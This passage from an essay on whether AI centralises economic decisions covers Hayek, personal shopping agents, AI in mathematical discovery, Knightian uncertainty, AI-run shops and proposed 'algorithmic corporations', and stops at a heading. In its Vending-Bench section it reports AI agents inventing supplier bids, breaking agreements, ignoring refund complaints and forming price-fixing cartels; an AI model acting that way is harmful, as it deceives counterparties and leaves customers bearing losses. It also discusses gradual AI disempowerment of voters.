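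In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model this would raise α, because the owner could do more without the headquarters. With two cafés, raising α from 0.5 to 1 would raise the threshold for λ from 2.5 to 4. AI might therefore increase both the gains from coordination and the ability to do without it, and the model doesn't determine which will increase faster. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could flow outwards from the headquarters, but argue that central control still has the advantage where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other. This seems right for a supermarket chain that saves money by pooling its orders, but two hairdressers on opposite sides of a country have much less to coordinate.

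Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI. In one innovation challenge, individuals working with AI did as well as teams without it. He points to Shopify and Amazon's marketplace as platforms that give small sellers sophisticated tools while leaving business decisions to them. The claim about business decisions is only partly true, because a seller on a large marketplace may choose her product and its price, but the platform decides how high the product appears in search results and what fee she pays.

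The two sides disagree about what would count as centralisation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this as a possible extension of the trend towards concentration, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be "radical decentralization". Whether such companies would centralise decisions depends on how many there are. Far fewer people would make decisions if one founder with AI replaced a firm of 5,000 people, but far more would if most of the 5,000 could start successful companies of their own.

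Control of AI can also be concentrated even when access to it is wide. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu warned that a large share of humanity could come to get its information from the same model. He thought that large language models might by their nature require a high degree of centralisation, and that the companies with the most data could keep others out. He named Google and Microsoft as the leaders. More companies now compete at the frontier, which makes a duopoly less likely, but there are still only a handful of developers, and their models might make the decisions of millions of people. Acemoglu concluded that people who want Hayek's decentralisation may have to accept more regulation to get it.

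### Central planning is a stronger claim

None of these arguments requires a planner for the whole economy. Hayek described monopoly as a "halfway house" between central planning and competition, because it delegates planning to organised industries. An economy could have a few enormous firms, each using AI to direct thousands of shops and factories, and still have prices and some competition.

Some writers think AI could replace markets altogether. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who claims that AI for the first time offers "a real alternative to the market signals". The hope is older than AI. The economist Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that in 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to run the Soviet economy,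 but the authorities balked at the price, over a trillion dollars in today's money.

In his Project Syndicate essay, Acemoglu gives two reasons why better computers would not rescue central planning. One is that a planner may not want what the population wants. About five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s, and he argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the cause was not a failure to calculate the right allocation and more processing power would not have protected them. The other is that Hayek was concerned with how people create information as circumstances change, as well as how they use existing information.

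Lynne Kiesling develops this second point in Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*. She was answering a Twitter thread in which Acemoglu asked whether Hayek would have accepted central planning if planners had vastly more computing power. She thinks the question misreads Hayek, because nobody has access to the contents of other people's minds, and faster computers don't change that. Some knowledge doesn't exist until a person has to choose. For example, Kiesling couldn't say in the abstract what she would pay for a can of sparkling water. At an airport, she might compare a $1.99 can with the free water fountain, but she might think about a $1.49 can quite differently after walking five miles on a hot day.

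This is a good reason to doubt a plan based on surveys of what people want, but a weaker reason to think a machine couldn't make a useful guess, since a phone can record the heat, how far Kiesling has walked and what she has bought before. A large retailer could also offer the cans at different prices in different places and see who buys them. That would still use a market to create knowledge, but one company would design all the trials.

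Cosmos Institute makes a similar argument about new products. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 even though its own research had suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. People discovered that they wanted one only after it existed, so existing data could not have shown whether it would sell. The example is convincing evidence of the need to try things, but it fits less well with the case for decentralisation, because Akio Morita, the co-founder of a large company, launched the Walkman against the objections of everyone else there. It supports letting Sony act without a ministry's permission more than it supports leaving decisions to people lower down in the company.

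The Cosmos Institute essay also replies directly to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig on tacit knowledge. A business owner asks for more time to repay a loan, and his bank manager senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, though she couldn't list these signs. A model could learn from recordings of such meetings, but somebody would first have to decide what to record and might leave out the important detail. The essay concedes, however, that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, considered driving a skill that theory couldn't replace, and cars now drive themselves. Lending may depend on social understanding in a way that driving doesn't, but the bank only needs software whose borrowers repay at least as often as the manager's do, and it can check that.

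The legal scholar Cass Sunstein bases his argument on unpredictability. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), he doubts that AI will be able to predict a coin flip any time soon, and he is even more doubtful about complex systems, whose parts influence one another. Local managers can't predict coin flips either, so unpredictability favours decentralisation only if many people making separate guesses cope with it better than one planner does. That seems likely, because a planner's wrong guess affects everyone at once.

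Together these objections make a strong case against planning an entire economy, but a much weaker one against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction that more decisions will move to the centre. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay explains the difference by comparing a human body with an ant colony. The body, like the colony, has no central planner, since individual cells do most of its work, but it is far more centralised. The reader thinks AI could make the world more like a body without making it fully planned.

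### Personal agents

AI agents could also spread decisions among more people. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using markets is costly. A company that buys something has to find a supplier, negotiate, write a contract and check that the supplier keeps to it, so employing people to do the work may be cheaper. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to do most of these tasks at very low cost. A café that joined a chain for its suppliers might then manage alone, using an agent to collect a hundred quotes and monitor deliveries. But AI also makes large firms cheaper to coordinate, so whether firms get smaller depends on whether that cost or the cost of using markets falls further.

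Many consumers choose a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phones, and phone companies profit from the mistake. An AI agent that knew a customer's habits could choose a better contract. It could also bargain for much longer than a person would. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 holiday rental while holding many other negotiations. Agents could also make it worthwhile to do things people otherwise wouldn't bother with, such as having a small piece of software written for one household.

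This is much closer to Hayek's picture than a headquarters is. The customer still knows what she wants and shares that knowledge with software that works for her, and many such customers still influence producers through what they buy. She also keeps the decision rights, as long as she can overrule or replace the agent.

But an agent needs information about what its user wants. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and many other things, some of which she notices only during a visit. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect buying a house to be harder for agents than selling one. Agents could also create problems for everyone by making some tasks too easy. If each job seeker's agent sends out hundreds of tailored applications, employers have more to read and may find it harder to choose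 well. Sellers might respond to better shoppers by making their prices harder to compare.

Who supplies the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which customers take from one website to another, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's own agent may be more convenient and have better data on the platform's products. But it may also steer customers towards whatever earns the platform the most, or fail to mention that another site sells the same thing for less. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* describes a shopper who saves hours of work and gets a price she likes, but can't tell whether the agent found the best offer or had a reason to promote a sponsored one.

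Platforms may also refuse to deal with outside agents. Even if they don't, the companies that build the underlying AI models could come to dominate the supply of agents, leaving millions of personal agents dependent on a few developers. One of the paper's authors works at Amazon, which has an interest in the outcome, though Shahidi and colleagues openly discuss the temptation for platforms to favour themselves.

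### An experiment with a market of agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated a market to study how such agents behave. Each customer and each business had its own agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller one had 33 and 99. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might ask for empanadas at a restaurant with free parking, and her agent would search for restaurants, message them, receive offers and pay for one of them.

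In the experiment, a customer valued a completely suitable order at twice its average price and any other order at zero. If she needed parking and her order cost $20 on average, she gained $22 when her agent bought it for $18 at a restaurant with parking, but lost $18 when the restaurant had none.

When the marketplace gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers. The proprietary models did worse with an ordinary search, where agents wrote their own queries and received ten results at a time. They still did better than a rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without checking for parking or other amenities. This is some evidence that agents can obtain useful local information by asking for it.

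Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran on its minimal reasoning setting, so its result may understate its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini contacted all of them but didn't make better choices.

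All the models also tended strongly to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues found that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good offer. In a real market with such agents, a restaurant might gain more by replying faster than by improving its food. If most customers used the same few models, their agents would share this weakness, and individual shoppers' mistakes would no longer tend to cancel out.

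These were 2025 models in an artificial market, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that the harm from longer lists may come partly from their design of the market. Newer agents may well compare offers more carefully. But somebody would still have to run the search, and the agents came closest to the ideal when the marketplace had already narrowed the businesses to three.

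## What people contribute to the discovery of new ideas and products

The shopping agents in Bansal and colleagues' experiment chose among existing restaurants. Somebody has to come up with the idea for a restaurant before an agent can choose it, and the growth models leave this step out.

Discovery has several steps, and AI is much further along in some than in others. Suppose the cook from the first section notices that nurses coming off the night shift have nowhere good to eat. She theorises that the nearby cafés offer them breakfast, but at seven in the morning they want dinner. She thinks of some dishes, tests them from a van outside the hospital, and then judges whether the idea is worth pursuing.

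### Noticing a problem

The economist Israel Kirzner considered noticing opportunities the essence of entrepreneurship. In *Competition and Entrepreneurship* (1973), he describes markets as full of opportunities that nobody has seen yet, the simplest being a good that sells for less in one place than in another. The profit goes to whoever is alert enough to notice the difference. Alertness is different from searching. Someone looking for a phone number knows what she lacks and can decide how long to look, but nobody can plan a search for an opportunity she has never thought of.

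Software now finds price gaps far better than people do, but unmet demand is harder to find. If nurses want a dinner that nobody near their hospital sells, no sales record will show it. A cook may know about it because her sister is a nurse, which is an example of Hayek's local knowledge and doesn't require any special human faculty. But if the nurses complain to a chatbot about the food near the hospital, the company that runs the chatbot could learn of the problem before any cook does.

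Earlier in 2026, in *To work for us, AI must not think for us*, the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik still regarded choosing and framing research questions as his own job. By November he had lost this confidence. In a column carried by Mint, he writes that he had clung to the view that people would come up with ideas and AI would carry them out, but his chatbot kept suggesting other things to look for and other ways to frame a project, often before he had thought of them.

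He then tested it on an imaginary shortage of home care workers in 2027. It produced a memo outlining federal grants, changes to Medicaid pay and a visa programme for carers, along with a political strategy he hadn't asked for. When he told it to ignore political realities, it produced a plan to draft young people into a National Care Corps and convert empty offices and malls into "care districts". It also turned one of his manuscripts into a stand-up routine, which made him laugh so hard that he worried what passers-by would think.

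This is one expert's impression, and Rodrik raised the care crisis himself. The care corps isn't very new, since for decades many young German men looked after old people instead of doing military service. But a human adviser would probably have drawn on the same precedents. The suggestions Rodrik hadn't asked for are better evidence, because finding a question that an experienced economist has missed and wants to pursue is a large part of noticing a problem. The New Indian Express' *Modern-day Ulysses on AI sea*, a reply to Rodrik, compares this with the loss of long division. With long division people gave up only a method, whereas they are now handing over the judgement about which questions to pursue.

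AI may already be choosing some of the mathematical problems it works on. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. This is unconfirmed, as OpenAI didn't reply when a magazine asked about it.

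### Theories that go against the evidence

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that people are indispensable because they form theories that the existing data don't support. A language model learns which words tend to go together, so on their account what it treats as true depends on how often people have written it. A model trained on everything available in 1633 would have rejected Galileo's claim that the Earth orbits the Sun, because far more texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe. It would have been more likely to accept astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

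Felin and Holweg call a belief that goes beyond the evidence a "data-belief asymmetry", and argue that new knowledge depends on such beliefs because they lead people to gather new evidence. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird weighing more than 50 pounds could fly, and that the largest flying birds had trouble getting off the ground. He concluded that people would never fly. Centuries of failed attempts supported his conclusion, and Lord Kelvin shared it. The Wright brothers believed people could fly, and built a wind tunnel to measure the lift of many small model wings, data that people who accepted LeConte's argument had little reason to collect.

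Felin and Holweg even claim that a language model is "not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems", which is no longer tenable. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in a plane. A system that could only repeat the prevailing view should have supported the conjecture. The model probably succeeded partly because developers now also train models by rewarding answers that pass a check, regardless of how many people agree with them.

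A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. A valid counterexample disproves a mathematical conjecture at once, however unpopular the counterexample is. The Wright brothers had no such proof, and had to decide whether each failure meant that their theory was wrong or only that a wing was the wrong shape.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in a similar position. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of prediction model. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for experiments. The researchers who had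 written the two papers then graded what the agents wrote.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled those the original authors started with. But they gave up on good hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap", and it closely resembles LeConte's reasoning from birds.

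Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could consult a separate AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft, and they responded to its criticism mostly by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approaches. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, though developers have released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development needs open-ended research like this. If most AI development is improving a known score, the rejections are compatible with Anthropic's claim that Claude already leads part of the company's research.

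People in general do not have the Wrights' judgement. Most of those who built flying machines against the evidence had bad theories, and a reader in 1633 could not easily have told that Galileo was right and Brahe's astrology was wrong. Having many people helped because they stubbornly held different theories, and somebody could find out later which ones worked. This is an argument for many independent experimenters, and it would also apply to AI if different systems persisted with different theories.

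### Generating and checking candidates

AI has made the most progress where a computer can check the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, asked Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by Erdős, to choose the unsolved ones he thought most significant and difficult, and he chose 68. Models had $300 and 72 hours for each problem and had to submit their answers in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the first run and that four other models solved none.

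Astra solved three more problems when Epoch AI tried again with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, but no successful attempt cost more than $1,384, so nearly all the money went on failures. Inventors also fail most of the time, but they can't usually try hundreds of times in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release.

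That release covers 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that the company published only the results it judged significant enough, so 372 out of 4,000 is not a plain success rate. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well.

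At the end of November, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal at the frontier of mathematics. Sutherland expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

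Even when a proof passes Lean's checks, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nobody had yet done this for the new results when Leech and colleagues wrote in October.

OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, shows how this can go wrong. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but apparently by a different argument from the one in the paper, which people had spent a month trying to follow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is also withholding a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of particle physics while five physicists try to convince themselves that it is correct.

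In Restrepo's terms, checking has become a bottleneck. People still do much of it, but that may change. For the Erdős problems that nobody had yet translated into Lean, Epoch AI used software to write the formal statements, so Bloom only had to review them.

It can also be hard to tell whose idea a result was. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. In August 2026, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One of them concerned a problem in group theory. Scientific American reports that the press release seemed to overlook two recent papers by people who had made important progress on the problem, although OpenAI's mathematicians tried to give proper credit in their own paper. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes accused OpenAI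 of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

Biology has had a similar dispute. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have made a real contribution, but if the group is right, people did much of the noticing and framing. Such cases are poor evidence that AI can do those steps alone.

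### Deciding what is worth having

A proof is valid whether or not anybody likes it, but a product like Postrel's cat-eye contact lenses is an improvement only because some people want it. This seems to give people a permanent role in discovery, since a machine with complete information about optics would still need information about what people want to look like. Some of those wants don't exist until a person sees the product, as Kiesling argued about sparkling water, so somebody has to try it.

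The role may be very passive, though. A farmer who tries several feeds and keeps the one his cows prefer lets them define what counts as better feed, but nobody would say the cows take part in agricultural research. People could influence AI-designed products in the same way, by accepting some and refusing others. They would have somewhat more power than the cows if they could also choose which products AI works on.

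Mathematics needs this kind of judgement too, because there are far more true statements than anyone cares to read. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) relies on mathematicians' opinions to decide which open problems matter. Bloom expects every mathematician to find some problems on such a list that don't seem to belong.

Mathematicians also disagree about what they want from a proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts "AI slop", and a colleague of Melissa Lee's at Monash University couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. If the point of mathematics is for people to understand why something is true, an unreadable proof is only partly useful. But it might satisfy an engineer who needs to know whether a faster algorithm is possible.

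### Schumpeter's forecast

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter expected entrepreneurs to become obsolete because "innovation itself is being reduced to routine". He wrote that teams of specialists at large companies could produce what was required in predictable ways, and could calculate things that had once taken a flash of insight. Entrepreneurs had also been needed to overcome people's resistance to new products and methods, but he thought this would matter less as the public got used to constant change.

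He was at least several decades early. Corporate laboratories grew enormously after the war, but many of the first successful personal computers came from firms such as Apple and Commodore, which had far smaller research staffs than IBM. The laboratories had made it routine to work through problems a company had already identified, but they were less good at deciding which other problems to work on.

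OpenAI's work on 4,000 mathematical problems looks much more like the routine innovation Schumpeter had in mind. The company gave the problems to a model in bulk and got hundreds of apparent solutions, many for less than the cost of a short research visit. If models can also propose good questions, as Rodrik's experience suggests, compiling the list of problems could become routine too. The failures in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggest that this hasn't happened yet in research where answers can't be checked automatically.

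Schumpeter's specialists were also employees, and an engineer whose company rejected her idea could leave and try it elsewhere. A model cannot leave, so if one company's software generated most of the ideas in an industry, the discarded ideas might not be considered elsewhere unless other people or models came up with them independently.

### Whether AI users try different things

So far, language models tend to come up with the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers said either that time is a river or that time is a weaver. For each pair of models, the average similarity in meaning between their answers was between 71% and 82%, even when different companies had built the models.

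In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave people and a range of language models the same standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. A mix of models is therefore unlikely to produce as much variety as a group of people, at least when all the models get the same simple prompt. Companies train the models on much of the same text and by similar methods.

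Better prompts help more. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) had GPT-4 suggest products for college students that could sell for under $50. With ordinary prompts, its ideas were less varied than those of groups of people. They became nearly as varied with the best prompt, which told GPT-4 to list short titles, then make the ideas bolder and more different, then describe them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models for several answers at once, with a probability for each, and got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as with a direct request.

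These methods make one user's list more varied, which helps a company that wants a hundred ideas and will test many of them. They do less for an economy in which a thousand cooks each ask for one restaurant idea. If the cooks all use the same prompt and take the first suggestion, many may still open the same kind of restaurant. The cook who starts from the nurses has an advantage because she gives the model a problem that the others don't have.

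*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in 41.3 million natural science papers. It used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively, and 22% less engagement between scientists.

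Part of the difference in output may arise because ambitious or well-funded scientists are more likely to adopt AI. The narrowing is also modest, at less than 5%, and the papers go back to 1980, so many used older machine learning rather than chatbots or agents. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to AI working best on subjects with plenty of data, which draws scientists towards established questions and away from new ones. Each scientist gains by choosing those subjects, so a better prompt would not fix this. Funders could pay for work on subjects with little data, but they would make the narrowing worse if they used similar models to choose what to fund.

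## Who takes economic risks and who bears the losses

When an unusual idea fails, someone loses the money spent on it. A cook who buys a van to try selling dinners to night nurses risks her own money. If an AI agent buys the van with a company's credit card, the agent makes the decision but the company bears any loss.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities of different outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. In one of Knight's examples, a champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly how many will, so he can treat the broken ones as an ordinary cost and charge slightly more for the rest. A cook who wants to sell dinner outside a hospital at seven in the morning can't do this, because hardly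 anyone has tried it and she has no failure rate to work from.

Knight used this to explain profit. If everybody knew the probabilities, competing businesses would all build the same expected losses into their prices and have nothing left after paying for labour, materials and capital. Profit goes to people whose judgement proves sound when the probabilities can't be calculated. It can also be negative, and Knight suspected that business owners as a group lose money. Knight wrote that with perfect knowledge, managers "would be laborers merely", doing routine work without responsibility.

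AI can turn some uncertainty into risk. A chain with records from thousands of shops can estimate how often a new branch fails. The cook could also ask a language model to estimate her chances, but without a long run of similar cases nobody could check how good the estimate was.

In a large company, hired managers make the decisions and shareholders lose money if those decisions are wrong. Knight called this separation "apparent", because the owners use their own judgement when they choose the managers. He thought they judged managers mostly by intuition about character. On this view, a company that puts an AI agent in charge of a shop still takes the risk, and uses its judgement when it chooses the agent. Unlike a human manager, the agent can first be tested over a hundred simulated years, but the simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought of.

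### An AI manager with somebody else's money

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. The company gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna chose the stock and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day.

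Five months later, Luna's $100,000 budget was down to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs bears these losses. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, which is far more than Luna's budget. It also employs the staff and guarantees their pay so that, as the company says in SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

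A human manager without shares in the business wouldn't lose the $40,000 either, but she could lose her salary and reputation, and might struggle to find another job. Luna has no salary, and if Andon Labs closed the shop, the same Claude model would go on working for other customers. One of the shop's employees did lose their job. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

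The shop is weak evidence about whether AI can run a business, because it is only one shop and the experiment itself may put customers off. SFGate's reporter wanted a can of Olipop, a soda, but had to ask Luna, the AI, for it by telephone because the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it to him. Luna thought he wanted a lollipop. The clerk told another publication that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

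In Andon Labs' earlier work with Anthropic, Project Vend, an agent sold snacks and engraved tungsten cubes in Anthropic's offices. It lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into steep discounts. It did better in a second phase, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. In a version with a vending kiosk at *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2025, two agents started with $1,000 and soon went broke. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* lists a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish among their purchases. We can learn little from these losses about how AI handles uncertainty, because purchases like the fish were hardly bets on unmet demand.

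Agents do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A run ends if the model can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged about $8,000.

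Some of the models made money at other people's expense. Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In another simulation by Andon Labs, described in its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs. The operator of a real machine would profit from this behaviour, and a customer who didn't get a refund would bear the loss unless she could hold somebody responsible.

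### Giving AI agents something to lose

With a single vending machine, the customer can sue the operator, but liability is harder to assign when many agents are involved. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household whose AI offers to speed up the internet connection. The owner taps "Yes", and the AI starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents built by other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can establish which agent made the decision or on whose behalf.

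Arbel and colleagues argue that tracing an AI's decision to its owner wouldn't be enough either, because the owner might have had no reasonable way to prevent the harm. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse to hold only Walmart liable, since the employee could most easily have prevented the killings.

They therefore propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each action would need a digital certificate linking that action to the A-corp and, through it, to a human owner. The AI manager could give subordinate agents limited permissions, much as a company lets some employees sign small cheques.

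The proposal relies on agents needing money and compute for almost any goal. A fine leaves the A-corp with less of both, so the agents running it have a reason to obey the law and to make their subordinates obey it. A-corps that fail to do this run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues say that AI doesn't have to feel fear or disappointment for this to work, as long as its behaviour tends to bring about particular results.

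The vending-machine agents do behave roughly like this, but they were told that only the final bank balance counted. Training can also improve behaviour without fines. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less than earlier models, and that it also earned less money.

A fine can deter an A-corp only if the A-corp has enough to lose. Suppose an A-corp with $10,000 can make $5,000 by skipping a safety check, and skipping it has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm, or $100,000 on average. The A-corp can't lose more than the $15,000 it would then own, so its expected loss is $1,500 and skipping the check is profitable. If it had a few million dollars, it would face the full $100,000 expected loss and run the check. But the owner could take the money out as dividends before anyone sued. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this,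 but think the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let its AIs spend some of the company's assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would ban algorithms from running businesses because he expects such businesses to be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make crime harder because each would have an identifiable owner. That depends on enforcement, and they would require banks, platforms and other businesses to check the certificates of the agents they deal with.

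Another objection is that A-corps would speed up the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Successful A-corps would accumulate resources, and AI might end up controlling a large part of the economy. This risk is inherent in the proposal, because fines work best on agents that already control a lot of money. Arbel and colleagues reply that the returns from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps, and voters could limit their size or exclude them from critical sectors. This is a reasonable answer while voters still have that power, but the objection is partly that they might lose it.

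Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, might reduce the problem. An insurer would hold the money for compensation, so the A-corp could stay small. But insurers have to estimate how often agents cause serious harm, and for new kinds of agent doing new kinds of work, that frequency may be uncertain in Knight's sense.

### Why bad bets can be good for everyone else

Careful people can all make the same mistake by learning from one another. Suppose a district is equally likely to be good or bad for restaurants, and several cooks decide in turn whether to open one there. Each has a private hint, perhaps from talking to people in the district, that is right 60% of the time. A cook who opens gains as much if the district is good as they lose if it is bad. Each cook sees the earlier cooks' decisions but not their hints.

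The first two cooks get discouraging hints and stay away. The third gets an encouraging one, but she can work out what the other two heard, and two hints against one leave only a 40% chance that the district is good. She stays away too, as does everyone after her for the same reason, and the hundredth cook knows no more about the district than the third did. In a good district, there is a 16% chance that the first two hints are both misleading, in which case nobody ever opens a restaurant there.

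Suppose the third cook is overconfident and believes her hint is 80% reliable. She puts her chances at 64% and opens. The fourth cook can infer that the third had an encouraging hint, so if her own is encouraging too, the evidence is balanced and she may well open. In practice she can also see through the window whether anyone is eating.

*On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) uses a model of herding to explain why overconfidence persists. Overconfident people act on their own private information instead of copying others, which reveals that information and benefits the rest of the group. They also make more mistakes and fail more often. The best proportion of overconfident people balances less herding against more failures, and it depends on the size of the group, how overconfident these people are and how accurate private information is.

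In Bernardo and Welch's model, people learn from an entrepreneur's choice itself. With real businesses, they can also see the results, which are often more useful. The next cook can learn from a failed restaurant to be wary of the rent, and cooks who risked nothing to discover an idea can copy it from a successful one.

### Whether AI would make those bets

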